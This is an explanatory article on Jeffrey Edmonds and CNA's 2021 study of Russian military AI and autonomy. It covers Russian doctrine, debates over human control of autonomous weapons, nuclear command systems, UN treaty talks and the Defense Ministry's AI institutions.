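# Jeffrey Edmonds and CNA on Russian military AI and uncrewed systems

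## Who is Jeffrey Edmonds, and what did his team at CNA set out to learn?

Jeffrey Edmonds is an American analyst of the Russian military and the first-listed of eight authors on a long Pentagon-commissioned study of Russian artificial intelligence (AI). *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Russian government, state companies, universities and armed forces were developing AI, and what Russian officers hoped to do with it. The team worked from open sources and finished in May 2021, nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

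### Edmonds's career

Edmonds graduated from the US Military Academy at West Point and served 28 years in the Army, on active duty and in the reserves, with tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. He worked as a military analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, covering subjects from South Asian insurgencies to Eurasian security. He then became director for Russia on the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy, and was acting senior director for Russia during the 2017 presidential transition. He also led a review of US policy toward Russia that resulted in a strategy the president approved, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute where he had a project on US-Russian relations.

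Edmonds was a senior research scientist at CNA when the 2021 report came out. He later returned to government as senior adviser to the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs, where his portfolio included Russia and the war in Ukraine. He is now a senior analyst at CNA and the founder of True North Policy, a small geopolitical consulting firm, according to the *Jeffrey Edmonds* page of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct senior fellow.

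Edmonds studies how Russian officers and officials see threats and plan for war, including their information and cyber operations. He is not an AI engineer, and he seems to have published little on AI under his own name since 2022. The recent items that CNAS lists for him concern the Mediterranean, nuclear doctrine, Belarus and a troubled Ukrainian brigade, and none has AI in its title. War on the Rocks' *Dmitry Gorenburg* page lists an August 2025 article on Russia's relations with India that Edmonds wrote with Jeff Kucik and two members of the 2021 team, Gorenburg and Julian Waller. Samuel Bendett, the second-named author, is the team member whose work centers on the technology. CSIS's *Samuel Bendett* page lists his research subjects as Russian military technology, uncrewed and autonomous systems, and AI.

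### How the team made the 2021 report

CNA is a not-for-profit research organization that takes its initials from the Center for Naval Analyses, the federally funded center it runs for the US Navy. It did this work for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon office in charge of bringing AI into the American armed forces. The office wanted to understand a field in which Russia made announcements almost daily but there was little American research. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* page calls the result the first major US study of Russia's main initiatives in AI and autonomy, and a baseline for judging later developments.

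The work took a year. The team began by publishing a newsletter every two weeks that tracked news of Russian technology and looked closely at particular military projects and organizations. It produced more than twenty issues, and the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center, a Pentagon information service, still carries the 23rd of CNA's updates. By compiling them, the team learned who worked with whom across the ministries, companies and military institutes, and where it needed to do more research. For the report, the team read Russian-language laws, official statements, product brochures, conference proceedings and the professional journals in which Russian officers argue about future war. The report is more than 250 pages long. It opens with a chapter on Russian power in general, for readers who know AI better than Russia, then covers law, the civilian economy, education, private firms,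 the armed forces and foreign partnerships.

Edmonds and colleagues admitted three limits at the outset. Their report was not a technical review. They warned that many of the people who speak and write about AI in Russia do not necessarily understand it, so they asked CNA's own Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence to help assess various claims. The military chapter relied on Russian news reports, while the chapter on government could draw on many official documents.

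That last limit matters most here because much of the news came from state agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, which pass on what the Ministry of Defense and the manufacturers choose to announce. In 2020, TASS reported that the army had used a drone "swarm" in its large annual exercise. In the technical sense, a swarm is a group of robots that solve a problem collectively. TASS reported that several types of drone had been "pooled" into one group, but the CNA team pointed out that the story left unclear how many drones took part and whether they had formed a swarm at all. Rostec, the state defense conglomerate, claimed that its new control system for robotic formations made them three times as effective. The team reported this as a claim, without test results to check it against.

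Secrecy distorts the picture in the opposite direction. Russian military journals published a lot about information warfare but much less about AI's part in it, and the authors suspected that classification was one reason. A study based on open sources will tend to cover the showpieces and miss whatever the Russian military kept secret.

### A measured finding and an alarming headline

The authors concluded that Russia's political and military leaders agreed AI was essential to the armed forces' future. These leaders wanted it above all for "information dominance", which means knowing more than the enemy and acting on it sooner. But Russia was short of trained people, depended on state companies and federal money rather than private firms, which might have taken more risks, and lagged behind the larger players in research.

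Some of the evidence for this second half comes from the opening chapter. Russia spent roughly 1 percent of its gross domestic product on research and development and received about 30,000 patent applications a year, against 515,180 in the United States in 2018. Russian factories and soldiers are paid in rubles, and by the chapter's estimate, military spending adjusted for Russian prices came to between $150 billion and $180 billion, which put the American advantage at about four to one. At market exchange rates, the Russian defense budget was only about $60 billion, a tenth or less of the American one. Production was a bigger problem than funding. Russia was good at prototypes but poor at serial production, often because a single supplier failed to deliver an essential component, and perhaps 5 percent of the defense budget went unspent each year and rolled over into the next. In 2021, there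 was therefore good reason to question how many of the new robots Russia announced would ever reach the army.

Based on this evidence, Edmonds and colleagues made a forecast that fell between the extremes of the time. They thought Russia was in no position to make breakthroughs in AI, and they did not expect it to gain a decisive advantage over the United States. But they thought it would still matter because it could follow close behind the leaders and use what others had invented. They compared AI with the internet, which Russia became a leader in using as a weapon despite contributing little to the basic research. The analogy is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than the figures. Cyber operations need skilled people and fairly little hardware, whereas an army that wants AI in its vehicles and aircraft has to build them in quantity, which they had just explained Russia struggled to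 do.

*A warning to DoD* (Eversden, 2021), a June 2021 story about the 2021 report in the defense-technology outlet C4ISRNET, opened by saying that the Russian military was "more technologically advanced than the U.S. realized". The report's executive summary contains no such finding. It makes no comparison with earlier American estimates, so it gives no basis for judging what the United States had realized. The story did mention the dependence on government money and the weak defense industry, but only in the third paragraph.

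The emphasis of the story, which Air Force Times also carried, seems to have come from its interviews. Bendett spoke of a "very different military" from the one that existed before Russia began its reforms in 2009, and said Americans gave it too little credit for its flexibility. Edmonds said the Pentagon should worry most about Russia's desire to use AI and autonomy for information dominance, including in electronic warfare and in space. He urged American planners to drop the old picture of Russians "just pounding you with artillery and tanks". The Russians would still do that, he said, but more efficiently and with better integrated forces. He also advised the Pentagon to watch Russia's work on uncrewed underwater systems that could attack American ships and submarines. Both men were judging the direction of the Russian armed forces as a whole, and they thought Washington was underrating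 them. Their views are compatible with the finding that Russia was behind in AI, but someone who read only Eversden's first sentence would have come away believing nearly the opposite of that finding.

Artiom Hildebrandt, a researcher at the University of Bonn, reviewed the study favorably and without outright criticism in the German journal *SIRIUS*, under the study's own title, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Hildebrandt, 2021). He praised it as a comprehensive overview that set Russian AI in its historical, economic and geopolitical context. He noted that Edmonds and colleagues had to rely on limited information, because Russian leaders do not usually disclose how far their AI-supported weapons have come, but he credited them with presenting many early systems. His summary goes further than the study in one place. He wrote that networked AI systems were meant to replace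 people almost completely at the tactical, operational and strategic levels of war. Edmonds and colleagues described this idea as speculation by Russian writers, who usually limited it to the tactical level and the level just above it.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

Such slips are easy to make because the terms are used loosely. An automated machine carries out a task by following steps its designer fixed in advance, as an autopilot does when it holds a set altitude. An autonomous machine works out, within limits, what to do in circumstances nobody spelled out beforehand. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and under the 2021 report's broadest definition, which comes from a standard AI textbook, a system has more autonomy the less it relies on its designer's knowledge.

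Artificial intelligence is software for tasks that people once thought only a human mind could do, such as recognizing a tank in a photograph. Engineers often use AI to make a machine autonomous, but either can exist without the other. A program that marks vehicles in satellite pictures for an analyst is AI, but it doesn't make a machine autonomous. A magnetic sea mine is autonomous without using AI, because it can sink a ship with nobody present.

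Edmonds's team described Russian systems using a scheme from Andrew Williams, who wrote about autonomy for a NATO command in 2015. Williams divided autonomy into seven abilities: having goals, sensing, interpreting what the sensors pick up, reasoning about it, choosing an action, evaluating the result and adapting. The team gave a Russian example of each. Their example of sensing was Bylina, an electronic-warfare system that monitors radio signals across the battlefield. For reasoning they chose Galtel, an underwater vehicle that has to avoid obstacles and find the best path while it maps the sea floor. They stressed that the scheme was a way of thinking about machines, not a taxonomy, and their examples support this. Two of them aren't weapons: a design for dredging platforms, and software that helps engineers develop aircraft turbines, which is hardly autonomous in any everyday sense.

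American policy asks a narrower question: who picks the target? The rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the authors quoted in its original version of 2012. It has two main categories:

- An **autonomous weapon system**, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator.
- A **semi-autonomous weapon system**, once activated, is meant to engage only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected.

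A missile that steers itself toward a ship is semi-autonomous if an officer chose that ship, but autonomous if it searches an area and selects a ship to hit. A weapon that can select and attack targets without waiting for an operator is autonomous even if the operator can watch and override it. The classification doesn't depend on how well a vehicle drives itself, so a robot tank could cross a field without help and still carry a semi-autonomous gun.

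The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text on January 25, 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the new version, called it "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported, and said that it set requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons without banning any particular system. The 2023 version was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the policy in March 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that.

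### The missing Russian taxonomy

In 2021 Edmonds and his colleagues found that the Russian military had no clear taxonomy of autonomous systems and no clear set of official definitions. They also saw little sign of a rigorous debate about where to draw the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous systems. Even "digitization" and "intellectualization", the words Russian officers used for the spread of computing and AI through the armed forces, had no official meaning.

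The closest thing to a definition was an entry in the Ministry of Defense's online encyclopedia. It describes a "robotic system" as one that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it, both autonomously and with an operator in the control loop. The entry's typical case is an uncrewed vehicle with elements of AI, navigation devices and mechanical arms. The uses it lists include destroying tanks, clearing mines and decontamination.

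Suppose the Russian army had two robot tank destroyers, one whose operator picked every target by remote control and one that found and attacked tanks by itself. Under the American directive, only the second would be an autonomous weapon. In the Russian encyclopedia, both would be robotic systems, as would a decontamination vehicle.

The authors were careful to say that the whole field has trouble defining autonomy, not just Russia. The Congressional Research Service notes that governments still have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons for use in international talks. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the American terms with one another, and that the terms may not draw fine enough distinctions for new platforms that use AI in new ways. CSIS goes further and argues that the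 software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

Still, an official using the American terms, whatever their faults, has to say who selects the target, while a Russian official in 2021 could call a machine autonomous without saying so. Outside analysts had to work it out case by case, usually from a press release. The authors' catalog of Russian systems, in an appendix, includes anything associated with "some level of autonomy and/or AI". An entry is evidence that a Russian developer was working on such a machine, but not that the machine could choose a target.

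## What does Russian military thought expect AI to do in war?

Russian officers had no agreed definition of autonomy in 2021, but they were fairly clear that they wanted AI to help them handle information faster than an enemy could. In a 2020 article in the General Staff's journal *Military Thought*, Maslennikov and his co-authors expected "intellectualization" to extend even to creative tasks. Edmonds and colleagues connected this ambition to older Russian worries about a permanent struggle with the West over information and a sudden American attack from the air.

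### Information confrontation

"Information confrontation" is the Russian term for a constant contest between states over information, in peacetime as well as in war. Its technical side concerns networks, sensors and command systems, and its psychological side concerns what people believe.

The technical argument for AI is that a headquarters receives more data than its staff can read in time to use. Satellites, drones, radars and computer networks all report on the battlefield at once. Software that sorts these reports, picks out likely targets and predicts the enemy's next move lets one side see and strike first. Russian leaders wanted this "information dominance" above all.

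Dominance also means denying the enemy the same advantage. Russian specialists in electronic warfare wrote about "disorganization", which means disrupting an enemy's command and control until its forces cannot keep up with events. Other writers then extended the idea to many kinds of attack. For example, a 2018 article in the Russian navy's magazine discussed using AI to confuse an enemy's logistics with a false picture of warehouses, supply hubs and stock reports.

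Much of this thinking came from the United States. Russian officers had studied American "network-centric warfare", which links units and sensors at every level into a single network, and they wanted something similar. Edmonds thought this ambition should worry the Pentagon most. In the 2021 interview that Air Force Times carried, he contrasted it with an older Russian military that struggled to "see" the battlefield and relied on "brute force". His concern makes sense, since an army that already has a lot of artillery becomes much more effective when it knows where to aim.

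The psychological side worried Russian leaders at least as much. They believed that Russia was in a continuous low-level conflict, above all with the United States, over the information that reaches each society and how it affects people's attitude to their leaders. They expected AI mainly to make existing tools of persuasion more powerful. Evstafiev and Ilnitsky, writing in *Military Thought* in 2021, called digital technologies and AI "active tools for the de-sovereignization" of Russia. Sovereignty in this sense includes keeping foreign influence away from the population, so even a foreign website could violate it. In 2019 Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, had compared the potential damage from AI and other new technologies to that of weapons of mass destruction.

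These writers expressed alarm but gave little detail. The Russian scholar Evgeny Pashentsev proposed classifying AI threats in information warfare by the territory they cover, the damage they do, how fast they spread and whether they spread openly or in secret. These criteria aren't specific to AI and could equally be used to classify rumors. Edmonds and colleagues suggested that the writers gave little detail because cyber techniques lose their value once an adversary knows about them, or because the subject was too technical to simplify. Both explanations are plausible, though open sources can't confirm either. Some writers may also have been applying a fashionable term to an old fear, with no further detail to give.

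### The feared American attack

In the Russian view, the struggle over information could end in a shooting war. The United States would first stir up unrest to weaken Russia's leaders, then use the unrest to justify military action. The action Russian officers feared most was an "aerospace attack", in which aircraft and ships fire salvos of long-range precision weapons. They concluded from watching American campaigns in Yugoslavia, Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan that the United States used such attacks to cripple an opponent early in a war.

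Russia did not have a comparable strike force, so it invested in air defense. Russian strategists wanted AI for this because incoming weapons would arrive at different speeds and altitudes and on different paths, and defenders would have very little time to sort them and respond. Some claimed that only AI could deal with hypersonic weapons quickly enough.

In the nuclear version of this fear, an American first strike with precision missiles and cyber operations destroys much of Russia's nuclear force and its command system. Russia fires what it has left, and American missile defenses stop enough of those warheads to keep the damage below what Washington would find unacceptable. If this were possible, the United States would have a reason to strike first. Edmonds and colleagues called Moscow's assessments of American attack and missile defense capabilities "hyperbolic", but also wrote that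 it was hard to overstate how much the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 mattered to Russian thinking.

AI could make this problem worse for Russia as well as better. Russia's most survivable nuclear weapons are missiles on trucks, which are safe only while nobody can find them. Russian writers therefore worried about advances in satellite reconnaissance, but also hoped that AI would improve Russia's early warning.

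### The dispute over human control

If speed decides battles, people slow the system down. Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, the head of the General Staff's academy, accepted this conclusion. He wrote in January 2021 that the move toward greater autonomy was inevitable and that Russia had to plan for it. Commanders would go from controlling robots to "setting tasks" for them.

President Vladimir Putin said in December 2020 that weapons with AI would probably determine the outcome of future battles, but that people must ultimately control them and treat them as "faithful assistants". Yuri Borisov, then a deputy defense minister, argued in 2018 that the new technologies will not work without people because people create them. That does not follow, because people also create sea mines, which can detonate without anyone operating them.

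Vasily Burenok and two co-authors gave a better reason for doubt. They argued that AI systems, which learn from examples, would have too little training data to find the ingenious, high-risk solutions that a good commander might try. Denis Galkin and two co-authors thought AI might do more. They noted that existing military AI consisted of separate systems with no common environment in which to interact. If a country connected them, the systems might put together their own "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to destroying it, with no person involved in tactical combat.

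These men disagreed less than it seems, because Zarudnitsky was making a forecast, Putin was stating a rule, and Burenok was judging what machines could do. An officer could agree with all three and still not know which decisions he had to keep for himself. Edmonds and colleagues found no Russian account of where human control would end. Vitaly Davydov, the deputy head of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, which funds risky defense research, came as close as anyone when he said that a person would set the robots' task and keep control of their actions. But if an officer orders a robot to hold a crossroads and the robot then decides whom to shoot, the officer has set the task, and it is hard to say whether he has kept control.

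Russian military thinkers believed full autonomy was inevitable largely because of how they saw American and Chinese intentions. Edmonds told Air Force Times that this belief was part of a wider Russian view of the United States: "where we have an advantage, we're just going to keep pushing". Officers who assume this will prepare for autonomous American weapons whatever the stated US policy is.

Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, pointed out that Americans, like Russians, were urging their government to compete, and that each country's preparations gave the other a reason to continue. She rejected the idea that technology follows a fixed path, because governments decide how to use it. She also warned against assuming that Russians ignored the ethics. Some Russian scientists openly favored regulation. Sergei Abramov, an industrial director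 at Rostec, said an operator should be completely certain of the target before switching a weapon to fully autonomous operation.

### Nuclear decisions

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for any rule about human control because the most important decision must be made in the least time. Russia appears to follow a policy of "launch on warning", which means firing its missiles once it detects an incoming attack, before the attack can destroy them. In February 2021 TASS reported plans to upgrade Russia's warning radars with AI to help them measure and assess threats. According to the reporting, no part of the system would "think" on its own.

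Russia also seems to have kept Perimeter, a Soviet system nicknamed "Dead Hand" that officers switch on during a crisis. If its sensors detect a nuclear attack and the country's leaders are dead or out of reach, it can order the surviving forces to retaliate. A human crew is supposed to compare the sensor readings with the authority the leaders have delegated, so the system isn't fully automatic, as far as outside analysts can tell.

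Perimeter may reduce the pressure to launch early. Leaders who trust it can wait to see whether a warning is real, because they know Russia can retaliate even if they are killed. Edmonds and colleagues inferred from the system's design that Russia preferred semi-automatic systems to fully automatic ones for launch decisions. That inference is reasonable, but Soviet engineers chose the design decades ago, with the technology of the time, so it may be weak evidence of what their successors would do with AI.

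The article by Galkin and his co-authors is more recent evidence. They imagined networks choosing their own targets in battle, but in nuclear matters they wanted AI used only for analysis, with people making the final decision. Their account of the American debate was selective. They discussed a 2019 article calling for an American "dead hand", but did not mention that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan had publicly rejected the idea. Shanahan was then director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, for which CNA did its study.

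Nadibaidze found a similar caution among Russian leaders and connected it to the memory of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a satellite warning of an American attack was a false alarm. Petrov's case also shows the limits of requiring a person to decide. He was useful because he doubted the warning. A leader who has only a few minutes to act and sees only what the software has selected may formally make the final decision but have little chance to decide differently.

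Even after a human decides to launch a weapon, a machine may make some of the choices. The Avangard is a nuclear glide vehicle that maneuvers on its way down. Its lead designer, Herbert Efremov, said that it calculates its own path before launch and that nobody knows the route, not even the Russians who fire it.

### Russia's case at the United Nations

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members make decisions by consensus. Russia took part but opposed new rules. By 2021 its diplomats were making three main arguments:

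- Countries had not agreed on a definition, and a ban written too early could hold back useful civilian technology.
- International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, already covered such weapons.
- The weapons did not exist yet.

Russian delegates demanded a definition of autonomous weapons and wanted the talks to cover only "fully autonomous" systems, which they said did not exist. That would have left the talks with no existing weapons to cover. Yet, as Nadibaidze noted, Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu announced in May 2021 that Russia had begun producing combat robots able to fight on their own. Shoigu may have been boasting, but his statement contradicts the delegates' claim. Nadibaidze also reproduced the Defense Ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapon system, which includes equipment that a person controls remotely but excludes munitions. It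 therefore seems to leave out loitering munitions, the drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves by striking a target.

Gerald Mako describes the more recent Russian position in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). Russia accepts that people must remain responsible for lethal force, but insists that each state may decide how to exercise control. A commander could exercise it by limiting the area, the time or the types of target, and by keeping the ability to call off the mission, without approving each shot. This partly answers the question of where human control might end, which the Russian military debate had left open in 2021. But Russia rejects any common international standard, including "meaningful human control". Edmonds and colleagues had written that Russia supported that phrase as a possible point of agreement, so either Moscow's position has hardened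 or its earlier support was weak.

Russian diplomats also argue that autonomous weapons can spare civilians, because machines do not get tired or frightened. Mako answered by citing the war in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, an increase of 120 percent in a year. This is strong evidence against Russia's conduct but less direct evidence against its argument about machines, because human operators steer some of these drones through a fiber-optic cable and can break off an attack at any moment. Russian crews have used them to hunt civilians. The failure of human control to protect those civilians is a problem both for Russia, which treats human responsibility under existing law as a sufficient safeguard, and for anyone who expects a requirement of human control to be enough.

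The diplomatic dispute peaked in November 2026, at the convention's review conference. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 130 countries in favor of a binding agreement. Russia held up the opening day by disputing observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) described how the text was weakened over the final night. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning, the draft proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, both had been removed, and the countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus,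 an instrument" whose legal status they left open.

Løvold, who favors new rules, also blamed the United States, which had likewise argued that existing law was enough, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. The convention's 128 members will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Edmonds and colleagues predicted in 2021 that Russia would keep preventing the convention from restricting such weapons, and so far they have been right.

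### What the war in Ukraine changed

Nadibaidze's study came out in January 2022, a month before the full-scale invasion, and largely supports the CNA team's account of what Russians hoped to gain from AI. She put more weight on motives other than rivalry with America. Russia has very long borders to patrol, a shrinking supply of soldiers and a smaller defense budget than the United States or China. Its leaders also see advanced weapons as proof that Russia is a great power, much as they see nuclear weapons and space exploration.

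The fullest comparison for the years since then is Puranen and Kukkola's *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (2025), which covers Russian and Chinese military writing from January 2014 to October 2024. They identified seven Russian assumptions about AI. Russian writers expect it to improve command, fill the battlefield with robots, determine which side has better information, transform military power, affect nuclear deterrence and support Russia's sovereignty. They also see it, though they seldom say so outright, as an asymmetric weapon, a fairly cheap way to offset richer opponents' expensive strengths. Some claim that AI could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective, but that range is too wide to be much use for planning.

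Most of this would have been familiar to a Russian officer in 2021. But the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence of continuity than it looks, because they share some sources. Puranen and Kukkola also relied on the articles by Zarudnitsky and by Galkin and his co-authors, which predate the invasion. And they combined ten years of writing into a single list, which helps identify what Russian authors have in common but makes it hard to see what the war changed.

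Puranen and Kukkola identified one clear shift. Before 2022, many Russian theorists thought that armed force was becoming less central to war and that a country might win through information, deception and pressure on the enemy's society, perhaps without much fighting. The invasion of Ukraine turned Russian attention back to winning large conventional wars, "at least momentarily", they wrote. Many Russian scholars also came to see the war as a showcase for AI in drones, air defense, electronic warfare and command, but Puranen and Kukkola called AI "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" in the war so far. The Russian journals they reviewed run only to October 2024, however. By April 2026, Mako was describing drones that used machine vision to navigate and recognize targets, with people still making the final decision to attack.

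The war does not seem to have settled much about human control. Russian writers still expect the most advanced robots to eventually choose targets and act on their own, though they think these robots will take 10 to 15 years to develop. In command, they give AI a supporting role, while Chinese writers look forward to a "hybrid intelligence" in which people and machines plan operations together. The Russian view resembles the pattern in Galkin's article, where machines are free to act at the front and people are in charge at the top.

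Scholars have drawn opposite lessons from Ukraine. Some see the slow fighting and heavy losses as proof that mass armies are futile, and want AI for cyber operations and propaganda that could win a war before it starts. Others conclude that speed and numbers still win, and want huge quantities of autonomous drones. It is hard to predict from the journals which approach the Russian military will choose. Puranen and Kukkola point out that while the theorists were writing about victory through information, the Ministry of Defense kept developing weapons for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence.

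## How did the Ministry of Defense organize its AI work, and what was AI meant to do for commanders?

While Russian officers debated in their journals how far to trust machines, the Ministry of Defense was creating organizations to build them. By 2021 it had a research town on the Black Sea, worked with a state foundation for risky projects and was planning a department devoted to AI. It wanted to give commanders decision aids, software that gathers and sorts reports and suggests what to do. The working parts of these systems mostly relied on human operators, but at the time they were easy to confuse with the AI that officials promised to add.

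### Era, the foundation and the AI department

The research town, or "technopolis", is Era, in the resort of Anapa. Putin told the ministry to study the idea in September 2017 and signed the decree creating Era on June 25, 2018, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Scientists in Military Uniforms*. Young officers work there alongside civilian specialists. Edmonds and colleagues reported that the ministry made Era its main site for AI research and testing in 2019 and opened an AI laboratory there in 2020.

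The Advanced Research Foundation is older. The Russian government founded it in October 2012 as a rough counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It has laboratories for flying, ground and underwater robots, and its projects include the Marker ground vehicle and the Vityaz deep-sea vehicle. In March 2018 the foundation proposed that Russia develop AI along four lines:

- image recognition
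- speech recognition
- control of autonomous systems
- support for weapons during their working lives, including maintenance and logistics

A ministry directorate known by its Russian initials, GUNID, oversaw Era. It also coordinated the contractors working on military robots and chose which AI projects to show at the army's annual exhibition. The ministry's 46th Central Research Institute worked on the methods behind the State Armament Program, Russia's long-term plan for buying weapons. Rostec, a group of some 800 companies and institutes, developed many of the products. In principle, software that recognizes tanks could start with money from the foundation, go to Era for testing, enter the armament program with the 46th Institute's help and be used in a Rostec weapon. Outsiders can't easily tell how many projects have completed that route.

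The foundation and Era were attempts to bring Russia's defense industry and civilian researchers together. The two rarely dealt with each other because the industry classified too much and neither side trusted the other, according to Chatham House, a London research institute. In 2021 Edmonds and his colleagues still could not tell whether private firms were joining the military's AI effort, and they suspected that some didn't want to.

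Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the scale of the reorganization showed that Russia was serious about fielding a force equipped with AI, as Tadjdeh reported in *Algorithmic Warfare* (2021), an article for National Defense magazine. New institutions show that a government wants such a force, but they are weaker evidence that it will get one.

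The ministry announced its plan for an AI department in the spring of 2021 and created it in August 2022 to bring AI into weapons development and pull together research scattered across the ministry's own departments, its institutes and the defense companies. In July 2022 it had adopted a formal concept for developing and using weapons with AI, according to Bendett's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (CNAS, 2024). In an unsigned follow-up of September 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia: A Year's Reflection*, some of the CNA analysts behind the 2021 report wrote that they expected the military's existing AI projects to report to the new department and thought it might become central to policy.

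Era's later activity is the easiest to trace. The US Treasury has sanctioned it, according to the database OpenSanctions. In June 2024 Denis Manturov, a deputy prime minister, held a session there on combat gear and drones and told weapon developers to work quickly, according to www1.ru's *«Время на доработку — считанные дни»* (2024). Era also still works on AI. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* lists it as a user of Platform-GNS, a software kit for training neural networks to recognize objects. The kit is free for defense companies, ministry organizations and universities. It comes from an AI center that the Zhukovsky Institute, an aviation research body, announced in 2019. Edmonds and colleagues included that center in their list of key players.

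The department and the foundation are harder to follow. Kateryna Bondar drew on Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels for her CSIS study, but she does not discuss either body. She attributes recent work on command software to orders from Defense Minister Andrei Belousov, a technical council on drone management that the ministry convened in September 2025, and civilian volunteers. The department may work in secret, but there is little public sign that it became the central authority the CNA analysts thought possible.

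### The center that was supposed to predict wars

The National Defense Management Center in Moscow, which opened on December 1, 2014, is the military's main command post. Its staff monitor the armed forces, including the nuclear forces, around the clock and track supplies, repairs and soldiers' health. They receive information from the lowest units and pass their analysis up to the country's leaders. Officials at the center claimed to watch weapons production too, through 700 cameras at 500 industrial sites.

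Most of this is record-keeping on a huge scale. Russian officials said the center used AI to collect and organize the information, which is a plausible and modest claim. In December 2019, Sergei Shoigu, then the defense minister, made the much bolder claim that the ministry had a system that could predict armed conflicts by comparing current events with a database of past ones.

Shoigu gave the example of Yugoslavia, which NATO bombed in 1999. The ministry would enter everything it knew about the attacking force: how many ships, aircraft carriers, planes and missiles it had, and whether it struck by day or by night. If a similar force later gathered near another country, the system would act as an "alarm clock" and warn that the same thing might happen there. He said it would also recommend a response, based on earlier mistakes.

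Edmonds and colleagues had doubts about the idea, which they compared with KAIROS, a DARPA program to give software "schemas", the typical patterns of events that people learn from experience and use to make sense of new situations. Earlier systems of this kind had either failed to match their schemas to real events or needed too much manual training to be practical. In the reporting on the Russian center, they found nothing like a schema and very little about how the center's system coded past wars or learned from mistakes.

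A more basic problem with Shoigu's example is that there have been only a few large American air campaigns, so the software has few cases to learn from. Fleets also gather much more often for exercises and shows of force than for wars, so an alarm based on counting ships would give many false warnings unless it also took account of politics, which Shoigu left out.

He also boasted that the center's supercomputer could store 236 petabytes of data, compared with the Pentagon's 12, and was about three times as fast. Even if these figures were right, they would measure capacity, not the quality of the forecasts. According to the sources that Edmonds and colleagues read, AI at the center would prepare information for human officers, who would make the decisions.

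The center's mission also covers the "socio-political situation" inside Russia. The authors inferred that Russian leaders wanted the center to watch for unrest at home because they feared American subversion.

### From sensor to weapon

Below the national level, Russian commanders rely on automated control systems, networks that collect, process, store and deliver the information officers need to direct troops and weapons. The idea is old and does not require AI. By 2021 the Russian military had an umbrella system made up of many smaller ones. It was based on a network called Akatsiya-M, which was supposed to show commanders of large formations the battlefield in real time. Edmonds and colleagues compared the umbrella system with Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors of all the American services.

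A 2019 drill by Russia's Caspian fleet showed how such a network operates. The fleet connected air, land and sea forces so they shared the same information. When a sensor detected a target, the data went into the network immediately. The control system, which had "AI elements" according to the Russian press, analyzed the data as they arrived. The command then chose the best way to attack that type of target, such as artillery for a group of trucks or a missile for a ship.

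People chose the method of attack in the drill, although *Izvestia*, the Russian newspaper that described it, said in its headline that AI would direct the ships' missiles. Most of the benefit probably came from connecting ships with aircraft, which let a ship fire at something that only an aircraft had seen. That depends on reliable data links more than on AI.

In June 2019 the military practiced defending Crimea against a simulated attack by 70 cruise missiles, the kind of surprise air attack its strategists feared most. A control system linked long-range S-400 air-defense missiles and short-range Pantsir systems with radar units, aircraft and the Black Sea forces. The personnel in charge said they were using lessons from Syria to improve the system. Edmonds and colleagues did not report how many missiles the defenders would have stopped, and a simulated attack can't show how well the data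 links would work under real jamming.

Human operators ran the Crimean network. The ministry hoped that a future version would use AI to find targets and distribute missile strikes among them without human intervention. *Izvestia* reported that AI did something similar in another air-defense drill that year. Algorithms at a radar base reportedly monitored the sky, matched each threat with the right weapon and sent Russian aircraft the direction of the attack. But conventional software can also assign weapons to targets, so we can't infer much from the label "AI" in such a story.

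### Aids for pilots and air-defense crews

The same goal applied to individual aircraft and vehicles. The pilot of a Su-35S heavy fighter has to follow many instruments while flying and fighting. The aircraft's onboard system, the IUS-35, uses several computers to combine their information into one channel. It helps the pilot find a target, position the aircraft and prepare the weapons. Russian sources call this help "intellectual support".

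These sources also credited the IUS-35 with raising sorties in Syria to ten a day by shortening flight preparation and tiring pilots less. This is one of the few measurable benefits claimed for a Russian decision aid at the time. It is weak evidence of AI, since simpler displays and faster checks could produce the same result, and the pilot remained in charge of the attack.

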